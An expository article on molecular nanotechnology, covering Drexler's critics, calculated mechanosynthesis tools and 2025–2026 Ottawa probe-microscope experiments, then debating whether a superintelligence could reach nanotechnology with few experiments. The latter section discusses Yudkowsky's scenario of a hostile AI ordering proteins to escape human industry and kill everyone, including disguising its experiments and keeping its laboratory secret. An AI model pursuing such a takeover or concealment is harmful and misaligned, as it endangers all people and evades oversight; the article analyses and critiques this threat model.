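### Surfaces, heat and friction

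The physicist Richard Jones accepts much more of Drexler's case than Smalley did. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he agrees that people will be able to make working machines out of single molecules, since cells are full of them. He has doubts about the stiff, diamond-like machines in *Nanosystems*, including whether they would behave like small versions of ordinary machines.

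One problem is that smaller parts have a larger share of their atoms on the surface. In a cube with 1,000 atoms along each edge, about 0.6% of the atoms are on the surface, but with 10 along each edge, nearly half are. Surface atoms have fewer neighbours to bond with and often shift into a new pattern, so a gear might not keep the shape its designer drew. Drexler's usual answer is to cover the surface with hydrogen or other atoms that use up the spare bonds.

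Jones also pointed out that heat keeps parts of this size changing shape, so they can't fit together as closely as parts in a car engine. *Nanosystems* includes calculations of this effect, and stiff materials reduce it. Friction is harder to judge. Drexler calculated that smooth, rigid surfaces could slide past each other with very little friction. But his machines would have a huge internal surface area and run at high power, so Jones thought that even low friction might overheat them. He expected more progress from designs that copy biology, in which soft molecules use random motion and stickiness.

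The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine the question. In *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, a version of a paper presented to the Academies' committee, Phoenix (2005) argued that several quite different routes might work and that choosing between them would take further study. In its 2006 report, the committee concluded that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but that nobody could reliably predict which reactions would be possible or what the error rates, speed and efficiency would be. It recommended funding researchers who could carry out experiments and connect them to the theory.

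That was a fair judgement, because Jones's objections concern effects that may be small or may ruin a machine, and a designer who calculates the known effects can't be sure of having found them all.

### The calculated toolset

Meanwhile, theorists had been designing tools to carry out the reactions. In 1991 Charles Musgrave, Merkle and two colleagues calculated that a tool ending in a pair of carbon atoms, with a spare bond at the tip, should pull a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published designs for a complete set of nine tools made from carbon, hydrogen and germanium.

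They used density functional theory to work out 65 reaction sequences with 328 steps in total, and examined 354 ways the steps could go wrong. By their calculations, the tools could build diamond, recharge one another after use and make more tools from a few simple gases. They expected the reactions to be very reliable at 80 kelvin (about −193°C) but only moderately reliable at room temperature.

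The set was a list of targets for experimenters, since nobody had made any of the nine tools and used it as planned. There had been some related progress. In 2003, for example, a team in Japan used a probe to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back by mechanical contact alone. But experimenters could seldom be sure which atoms were at the end of the probe, and contact with the surface could change them.

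### Turning the microscope around

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, solved this problem by swapping the roles of the microscope's tip and the surface it scans. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) replaced the sharp metal tip with a silicon probe that has a flat top tens of nanometres across. They scattered tall, narrow molecules over the silicon surface facing it. As the probe moves over the surface, each molecule acts as a fixed tip and produces an image of the probe's flat top. The molecule can then react with the spot it has just imaged.

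Each molecule has a rigid cage made mostly of carbon, with three legs that attach to the silicon. A germanium atom at the top of the cage holds two carbon atoms in a line. An iodine atom caps the outer carbon and keeps it from reacting too early. Chemists make these molecules in bulk, so the tips are all alike. If one changes, the researchers can move the probe to another.

To make the probe, Barrera and colleagues used ordinary chip-making methods to etch silicon into pyramids about 0.2 millimetres tall, then heated them to 1,200°C for five minutes. The heat blunted the points but left a clean, flat terrace on top. Test pyramids heated to 1,100°C for 30 seconds still had lumps tens of nanometres high. The team also tried shaping probes inside the microscope by touching them to the surface or applying a high voltage, but the results were much harder to control.

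The researchers first used the method to remove hydrogen. They covered the probe's silicon with hydrogen, then stripped the iodine from a molecule to expose a carbon atom. They lined up that carbon with one hydrogen atom and brought the two together with no voltage between them. The hydrogen moved to the molecule in 27 of 28 trials.

The experiment ran at 4.4 kelvin. When the two sides were farther apart, the calculated reaction barrier was about 1.2 electronvolts, some 3,000 times the typical heat energy at that temperature and far too high for the atoms to cross. As the two sides approached, the barrier shrank and then disappeared, so the hydrogen could move without heat, and the mechanical motion determined where and when the reaction happened.

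### Placing two carbon atoms

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same molecules to add carbon. They worked at 4 kelvin, as follows:

1. Choose a spot on the hydrogen-covered probe and take an image of it with an intact molecule.
2. Use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from opposite sides of a trough between rows of silicon atoms. This leaves two silicon atoms with a spare bond each.
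3. Move the molecule away from the spot and raise the voltage until its iodine atom comes off, which exposes the reactive carbon.
4. Line the molecule up with the middle of the prepared pair. Set the voltage to zero and switch off the automatic height control.
5. Bring the two sides together, separate them and take an image. Repeat this, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time, until the image changes.
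6. Move to another intact molecule and use it to inspect the result.

According to the team's simulations, the outer carbon bonds to one of the silicon atoms as the two sides come together. As they separate, the bond between the inner carbon and the germanium breaks, and the two carbons stay on the probe. Their free end then swings over and bonds to the silicon atom on the other side of the trough.

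The microscope can't identify elements directly, so the team compared its images with simulated ones and ruled out other arrangements. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) provides a useful check because it describes how to make the same structure by stripping hydrogen from two common gases on silicon. That method leaves the carbon wherever the gas molecules happen to land.

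The researchers then placed more carbon beside the first pair and on top of it. To lengthen a chain, they positioned a new molecule over carbon already on the probe, so that the incoming pair formed a carbon–carbon bond with it. The longest chain had four carbon atoms. These were the results for each step in making two four-carbon chains side by side:

| Structure after the step | Successes | Rate |
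|---|---|---|
| One two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Two two-carbon units side by side | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| A four-carbon chain beside a two-carbon unit | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Two four-carbon chains side by side | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the four rates are typical, someone who tries each step once will complete the eight-carbon pattern about 70% of the time. In nine of the 24 failures, the molecule pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom instead of leaving its carbon behind. The last step was less reliable partly because the new carbon could instead react with the finished chain next to it. The team also placed nine two-carbon units in the shape of an X. Units survived for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

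### Choosing which reaction happens

The same tool was much less reliable on bare silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that it left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Because they couldn't control which would happen, they could rarely build a chosen structure that took more than about five steps.

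Blue and colleagues then designed a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the two-carbon tip more strongly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team credits the improvement to swapping a single atom, but it also changed the legs, so the two effects are hard to separate. They used the tool to remove about ten silicon atoms in sequence, cutting an L-shaped pattern.

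These results give some support to both sides of the 2003 debate. On bare silicon, the original tool caused an unwanted reaction nearly half the time, much as Smalley would have expected. As Drexler had recommended, the researchers then changed the neighbouring atoms in one case and the tool in the other, and both changes worked. The carbon tool also released what it was carrying, so the sticky fingers problem can be avoided for at least some reactions. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 essay from a cryonics publication, concludes that both finger problems were matters of design rather than laws of nature. That seems right for the reactions tested so far, but those are still few: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing carbon on silicon and joining carbon to carbon.

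Jones's concern about surfaces also has some support. When Blue and colleagues removed two neighbouring silicon atoms from different rows of a bare surface, the atoms around the gaps rearranged into a new pair. On another bare surface, several new pairs formed while the microscope was taking an image. On hydrogen-covered silicon, the carbon structures stayed as they were, as they should if Drexler's answer to Jones is right. The experiments provide little evidence about heat and none about friction, because they took place in extreme cold and none of the structures has moving parts.

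### Why 93% is not enough

A success rate of 93% is excellent for a new kind of chemistry but far too low for building a machine. If each step works 93% of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07%. For an even chance of completing all 100, each step would have to work 99.3% of the time.

The silicon tool's perfect record doesn't show that it meets the standard for an assembler either. With no failures in 163 attempts, its true failure rate could still be nearly 2%. Showing by testing alone that errors occur less than once in 100 million operations would take about 300 million operations in a row without an error.

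Correcting errors is a more promising approach than avoiding them all. Drexler gave the basic formula in 1981:

final error rate ≈ error rate of each step × chance that an inspection misses the error

If 7% of steps fail and inspection misses one failure in 1,000, the final error rate is 0.007% per step, and more than 99% of 100-step sequences will be correct. The formula holds only if every error found can be repaired. Inverted-mode microscopy is well suited to inspection, because a fresh molecule can image the site after every step. Blue and colleagues also made a simple repair, using another molecule to remove a stray silicon atom that one of their operations had left on the surface. But nobody has yet shown how to undo most of the other mistakes, such as carbon bonded in the wrong place.

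### What theory predicted and what it missed

The molecules in Ottawa end in the same pair of carbon atoms with a spare bond as the hydrogen tool in the 1991 calculation, and they remove hydrogen as predicted, though from silicon instead of diamond. Theory did well here because moving the hydrogen releases about 2 electronvolts (46 kcal/mol), so an error of a few kcal/mol in the calculation would not have changed the result.

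Theory was much less useful when two outcomes had similar energies. Whether the carbon stays on the probe depends on which bond breaks as the two sides separate. Cowie and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.200 electronvolts for the bond to germanium and 5.139 for the bond to silicon. By those figures, the silicon bond should break slightly more easily, leaving the carbon on the tool. In the experiments, however, the germanium bond usually broke. The calculated difference is only about 1.4 kcal/mol, and the calculation used small stand-in molecules in place of the whole tool and surface, so the team needed experiments to settle the question.

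The detailed simulations of how the carbon moves are also weaker evidence of foresight than the 1991 result, because the team published them together with the experiments they explain. The team also learned by trial how hot to make the probe, how to recognize a spent molecule from its images, and how deep each approach should go.

The experiments also needed the tunnelling microscope, pumps for an extremely good vacuum, liquid helium, very pure silicon and custom-made molecules. But the wait for equipment can't explain all of the 34 years between the first calculation of the hydrogen tool and its use in Ottawa. By 1990 IBM researchers had a microscope that could position single atoms at liquid-helium temperature, and the methods for etching and heating silicon were not new. A well-funded team could perhaps have done the same experiments one or two decades earlier if somebody had thought of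 turning the microscope around.

Money and belief probably mattered too. Drexler complained in 2003 that American research had been held back by the belief that molecular manufacturing was impossible. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company supported the Ottawa work, and the three main papers each have about 40 to 60 authors. The history therefore gives some support to those who blame missing tools and those who blame missing ideas, though neither explains the whole delay.

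### The distance to a machine that makes machines

Drexler's simplest assembler would contain 20 million atoms. The largest carbon pattern made in Ottawa has 18, in nine separate units. At a rate of two carbon atoms a minute, without errors or breaks, placing 20 million atoms would take 19 years. Useful production would therefore require much faster placement, many tools working at once, or both.

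The atoms would also have to form a solid object. So far the carbon lies on the silicon surface in short chains, and nobody has used this method to build even a small block of diamond, let alone a gear or a bearing. *Mechanosynthesis* reports that the next stage involves carbon groups that include hydrogen. Some of these have two different ends, so the researchers will have to control which way each group points as well as where it goes.

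The tools also fall short of the paper designs. Each molecule performs one reaction, and then the researchers move on to a fresh one. Freitas and Merkle's nine tools were supposed to recharge and reproduce themselves, but the Ottawa molecules are made in a chemistry laboratory and can't yet do either. A machine that makes machines would have to build its own tools, the arms that hold them, and the parts that move and control the arms. At present, people do all of those jobs with a microscope billions of times larger than the structures it makes.

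## Whether a superintelligence could reach nanotechnology with few experiments

The laboratory in Ottawa needed dozens of people and hundreds of trials to make patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms. Some people who worry about advanced AI think a superintelligence could develop working molecular machines with very little laboratory work. Their critics, who include a computational physicist and the head of a nanotechnology company, think it would still need years of experiments.

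### Yudkowsky's scenario

In 2008 and again in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky described a scenario in which an AI designs a set of proteins and has existing companies make them. The proteins assemble into a simple molecular factory, which builds better machines from stronger materials. The scenario broadly follows Drexler's 1981 plan, with one very capable designer replacing generations of engineers.

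Yudkowsky uses the scenario to argue that a hostile AI could quickly stop depending on human industry and then kill everyone. He calls it a lower bound because he expects a superintelligence to find something better. Showing that the scenario fails would therefore not refute his wider argument.

The scenario depends heavily on prediction. The AI can choose proteins that fold predictably, but it also has to predict what they do once folded. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that cells already use proteins to make harder materials, such as bone and wood. It also notes that algae are solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can copy themselves in less than a day. These examples show that such machines can exist, but not that anyone could design a new kind without testing it.

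| What the AI has to predict | How well people can predict it now |
|---|---|
| The shape of each protein | Well, for most natural proteins and many designed ones |
| Which proteins bind to each other | Moderately; BindCraft's designs worked 46% of the time on average |
| What the assembled proteins do, and how fast | Poorly; researchers still have to measure it |
| Whether they can build parts from a stiffer material | Cells make bone and wood, but nobody has designed proteins that make machine parts |
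| How machines built from those parts behave | Only in theory, because nobody has made one |

Suppose the first factory needs 20 proteins, each of which has to bind to a partner, and that each design independently has a 46% chance of working. All 20 would work about once in 5.6 million attempts. Trying ten different designs for each protein would give a 96% chance of at least one working version of every protein, but the failed versions would still be in the mixture and might stick to the good ones. An AI whose designs each worked 99% of the time would succeed 82% of the time with only one design per protein, so a large improvement in prediction could make this step plausible, though the later steps would remain.

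### Feist's argument

Dankrad Feist, a researcher known for his work on the Ethereum blockchain, argues that the scenario could not work at the first attempt. He assumes for the sake of argument that self-copying molecular machines are possible and that an AI could learn from much less data than people need. But it would still need some data, and he thinks the necessary data about new molecular machines does not exist. To get it, good laboratories would have to build prototypes and report in detail how those prototypes failed.

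Feist considers four replies to his argument. One is that engineers already build some complex machines from a blueprint. For example, an experienced engineer can design a new circuit board that works the first time. Feist answers that this works because manufacturers have thoroughly studied every chip on the board, and that nobody has a set of molecular machine parts studied as thoroughly.

Another reply is that the AI could simulate everything, since physicists know the relevant laws. Feist agrees about the laws but says that nobody can apply them exactly to a large system. titotal made the same argument about band gaps. Physicists leave out many details when they derive a result, and often need experiments to learn which details they can ignore.

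The AI might also start from living cells, which already copy themselves. Feist accepts that this solves the copying problem, but he thinks making the cells communicate and carry out complicated instructions would be a huge research project in itself.

Finally, the AI could disguise its experiments as something else. Feist thinks this might matter in the long run, but in the short run he expects most of the missing data to be so specific to molecular machines that experiments on other things would not provide it.

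He concludes that people could delay this kind of technology by years if they wanted to, and could study very capable AI systems in the meantime. He expected the argument to hold for at least several more years, but not forever, because automated factories, capable robots and more research on molecular machines would all weaken it. Automated laboratories such as Ginkgo's are a step in that direction, though they still need a lot of human help.

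### The replies to Feist

Yudkowsky answered that the same style of argument would have ruled out protein structure prediction in 2008. Critics told him then that even a superintelligence might not be able to do it, and he considered it the hardest or least likely step in his scenario. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the structures of specially chosen proteins. AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near superintelligent, later did so for most natural proteins.

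AlphaFold's success is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that no AI will solve a given prediction problem. It is weaker evidence about molecular machines, because AlphaFold learned from a large archive of measured structures and no such archive exists for these machines. Feist added that proteins are made of a few standard units with familiar properties, which simplifies the problem, and that predicting what a protein does is still much harder than predicting its shape.

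Another commenter objected to Feist's point about simulation, arguing that an AI would need computationally intensive simulations only for a design's basic parts, just as a circuit designer can ignore the atoms inside a transistor. The AI could check its faster methods against slower ones and against published measurements, such as how water behaves as it heats up.

The objection is right that nobody has to simulate a whole machine atom by atom. But the AI still has to get the basic parts right, and in molecular nanotechnology these include the reactions that make and break bonds. If the AI is wrong about one of those, every machine that relies on it may fail.

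A third commenter thought Feist was too quick to generalize from human methods. The commenter argued that the AI needs only one working design out of an enormous number of possible ones, and can choose one whose uncertain details don't matter. Nobody can predict the swirls in a water pipe, for instance, but water still comes out of the tap. Feist agreed that engineers work this way, but replied that finding such a design usually takes many experiments, as it did for reliable transistors.

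### titotal's review of diamond research

In 2023 titotal reviewed progress on the diamond-like machines in Yudkowsky's scenario. Freitas and Merkle had started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. They planned to carry out mechanosynthesis on diamond, build complex structures with it, run many tools in parallel and finally make a factory. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030.

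Almost all of their publications were theoretical. titotal examined one about a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. In the calculations, the tool was stable by itself, but two such tools could fuse if their tips touched, and one could pull hydrogen off another. Removing the tool was also a problem, because pulling the carbon away with it took less energy than leaving the carbon behind. In simulations, a germanium version failed four times out of five and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper, using a more advanced simulation, reported that the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal found surprising.

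Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It began work on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few poor images. Moriarty told titotal that the trouble was keeping the microscope's tip in good condition. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface or applying a voltage. Diamond is too hard for that, so researchers had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. The team turned to silicon, where it used a tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch.

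The experimenters couldn't see the diamond surface well enough to know whether a tool had worked, so the theorists' tools were of no use to them. titotal thought that theorists would easily miss such a practical problem. The review concluded that the research was more or less dead, though it might revive, and that at the current pace such factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Supporters had been far more optimistic. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

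titotal also doubted that proteins would help with the later stages. A protein machine would not stop two tools from sticking together, and a soft, wobbling arm seems a worse way to hold a tool than a computer-controlled microscope.

### Whether calculations can guide the experiments

The head of a nanotechnology company, commenting on one of titotal's posts, wrote that existing programs were nowhere near accurate enough to find reliable ways to do mechanosynthesis on diamond. Programs that might be accurate enough require computing that grows as the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the electrons takes 128 times as much computing. Faster programs often have errors larger than the energy differences that decide which reaction happens. The commenter expected AI to be very helpful in designing larger parts, which move slowly and don't react, but thought the first machines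 would take years of laboratory work whoever designed them.

This comment's suggestion that the most accurate methods could handle nothing bigger than a helium atom was exaggerated. Chemists use such methods on small molecules, and Microsoft trained Skala mostly on the results. The comment's point about energy differences is much stronger.

One reply was that the failure of today's programs is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could write. It might find regularities that people have missed, or a limited class of structures that are easy to predict. The company head agreed that an AI might develop better approximations, but didn't see how it could tell which ones were right. AlphaFold's designers could compare its predictions with measured proteins, but nobody has measured the parts of a diamond-like machine. Some published experiments also can't be repeated, and an AI that only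 reads about them may be unable to tell which.

Slow, accurate calculations could provide some of those checks for small groups of atoms, but a method that passes them can still fail on other structures, as Skala did on crystals.

Another commenter gave 10,000 of the world's best scientists and engineers a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology if they could think for a billion years with limited computing and practically no experiments. The company head gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. The comparison isn't quite fair, because known laws determine how a given arrangement of atoms behaves, while nothing the scientists know determines the number of fingers. The scientists' difficulties would be the amount of computing needed and not knowing exactly how the atoms in a real sample are arranged.

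### What the 2026 experiments changed

The work in Ottawa has overtaken some of these statements and supports others:

| Earlier statement | After the 2026 experiments |
|---|---|
| Placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard (titotal) | Overtaken on silicon, where it usually works; nobody has done it on diamond |
| Routinely picking up and dropping atoms was a much harder problem than sliding them about (Moriarty) | Overtaken for a few reactions |
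| Nobody had assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with a probe (Moriarty) | Only partly overtaken, by short carbon chains |
| Diamond is very hard to work with (Moriarty) | Still stands, since the Ottawa team worked on silicon |
| Calculations are too inaccurate to guide experiments (the company head) | True for some reactions and not for others |
| Molecular machines have no well-studied parts (Feist) | Still true of parts, but a few reactions now have measured success rates |

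Calculation helps when the difference it predicts is larger than its usual error, as the two tools that Blue and colleagues tried on bare silicon show. For the original tool, which gave mixed results, the calculated strengths of the carbon's bonds to the tool and to the surface differed by only 0.03 electronvolts (about 0.7 kcal/mol), less than the usual error of such methods. For the much more reliable redesign, which had carbon in place of germanium, the calculated difference was 0.30 electronvolts (about 7 kcal/mol).

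A designer can therefore avoid some inaccurate predictions by choosing reactions that strongly favour one outcome. But the redesign is only modest evidence of what calculation can do, because chemists already knew that carbon bonds more strongly to carbon than to germanium.

A designer who insists on a wide margin will also reject some tools that work. Cowie and colleagues found that the original tool usually succeeded on hydrogen-covered silicon, even though their calculation slightly favoured failure. A cautious designer would have rejected it for that surface.

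The experiments have also begun to produce the kind of data that Feist said was missing, but an outside AI could not get all of it from the published papers. The company treats the data behind the bare-silicon experiments as proprietary, though it considers requests from academics.

### No experiments, few experiments or fast experiments

People who argue about Yudkowsky's scenario often conflate three claims: that a superintelligence would need no experiments, that it would need only a few, and that it could do many quickly.

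To succeed with no experiments, an AI would have to get every important prediction right before anyone built anything. Feist, titotal and the company head mostly argue against the claim that an AI could do this, and the evidence supports them. Even with the best calculations available to it, the Ottawa team could not predict the outcome of a single reaction when the energies were close, and a factory would need many reactions. Even the commenter who defended Yudkowsky against Feist at length leaned towards yes but would not bet either way at even odds.

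The claim that a few experiments would be enough is much harder to refute. An AI could choose designs with wide margins and save its tests for questions that calculation can't answer. It could also build tests into the design, so that an early machine tried several versions of the next part. Feist's objection that the data doesn't exist doesn't apply here, because the AI would be collecting it. The number of experiments needed would depend on how often the AI's untested predictions were right, which nobody knows for an AI much better than today's.

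How quickly a superintelligence could run many experiments depends more on equipment than on prediction. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could replace one slow, reliable test with many quicker, less reliable ones, or build devices that run the experiments faster than an outside laboratory could.

They also expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. During a week-long experiment, it could do the equivalent of about 190 years of human thinking. That would give it plenty of time to choose the next experiment well, but the current one would still take a week.

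titotal's main objection to fast experiments is that somebody has to build the laboratory. If the AI relies on people to do the work, it has to go at their pace, and if it wants a fully automated laboratory, people first have to spend years building one. A commenter replied that superintelligences with the help of a whole country could build it in a year or two, using people only as hands. They also disagreed about whether anyone would help. Secrecy matters a great deal in a scenario about a hostile AI, since a large laboratory is hard to hide, but a government or company that wanted nanotechnology could build one openly.

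### Estimating how long it would take

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, forecasts that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft "a year or two into this process". Cotra does not say they would do this without experiments, so the forecast is compatible with the agents running many experiments quickly.

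Epoch AI points out that the forecast combines two claims. One is that AI systems will improve very quickly once they do all AI research themselves, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The other is that enough of these systems could build such technologies within a couple of years, which hardly anyone has tried to check. To help fill that gap, Epoch AI proposed in July 2026 that a researcher take one precisely defined technology, fix some assumptions about the AI, estimate how long development would take, and then vary the assumptions to see how the answer changes. For example, the researcher might assume that each AI worker can do any job a person can do remotely and needs one H100, a common AI chip, to run.

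Epoch AI prefers studying particular technologies to forecasting economic growth, because we could know that output had risen a hundredfold and still not know whether anyone had built a particular machine. Engineers have studied future technologies in detail before, but usually without saying who would do the work. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for example, started from a 1980s design for a self-copying space probe and argued that humanity could begin colonizing the reachable universe within decades.

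A commenter on titotal's review had suggested a rougher method: estimate how many times more research nanotechnology needs than people have already done, spreading the probability over many powers of ten. For example, the commenter gave each further tenfold increase a 5% chance of being enough if the previous ones were not. At that rate, the odds would reach even after about 14 tenfold increases. The commenter also guessed that a million superintelligences would have about a 50% chance of success within a few years. That would require a much higher figure than 5%, unless the superintelligences could do an astronomical amount of research. titotal objected that computing power and equipment would limit them, and both admitted that their numbers were guesses.

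An estimate of the kind Epoch AI wants would have to follow the longest chain of steps:

total time = the sum, over every stage in the longest chain, of (time to get the equipment + rounds of testing × cycle time)

For molecular nanotechnology, it would need at least these inputs:

| Input | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What counts as success | A protein machine that copies itself is a very different goal from a factory that makes diamond parts |
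| The starting point | Proteins and probe microscopes need different equipment |
| The number of new reactions and parts | Each one may need tests of its own |
| The share of them that calculation gets right | The rest will need redesigning |
| Rounds of testing for each failure | Better reasoning could save a lot of time here |
| Cycle time | Making new molecules, preparing surfaces and inspecting the results all take time |
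| The number of instruments, and how fast people or robots can build more | This limits how many tests can run at once |
| The error rate, and the share of errors that can be repaired | Together they limit how large a structure can be |
| Faults that appear only in a complete machine | They add rounds at the end, when each one takes longest |
| How long a machine takes to copy itself | One machine is of little practical use |

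The Ottawa experiments provide a first estimate of the error rate for a few reactions. Researchers could measure how often calculations are right by publishing their predictions before they try each new reaction. The number of rounds of experiments is harder to estimate, because it depends on how well the AI learns from each failure.

A short estimate of how long AI systems no better than human experts would take to reach nanotechnology would be more informative than a long one, because a superintelligence with the same equipment should be at least as fast. If the estimate were fifty years, a superintelligence might still find a shorter chain of steps that the estimate had left out.
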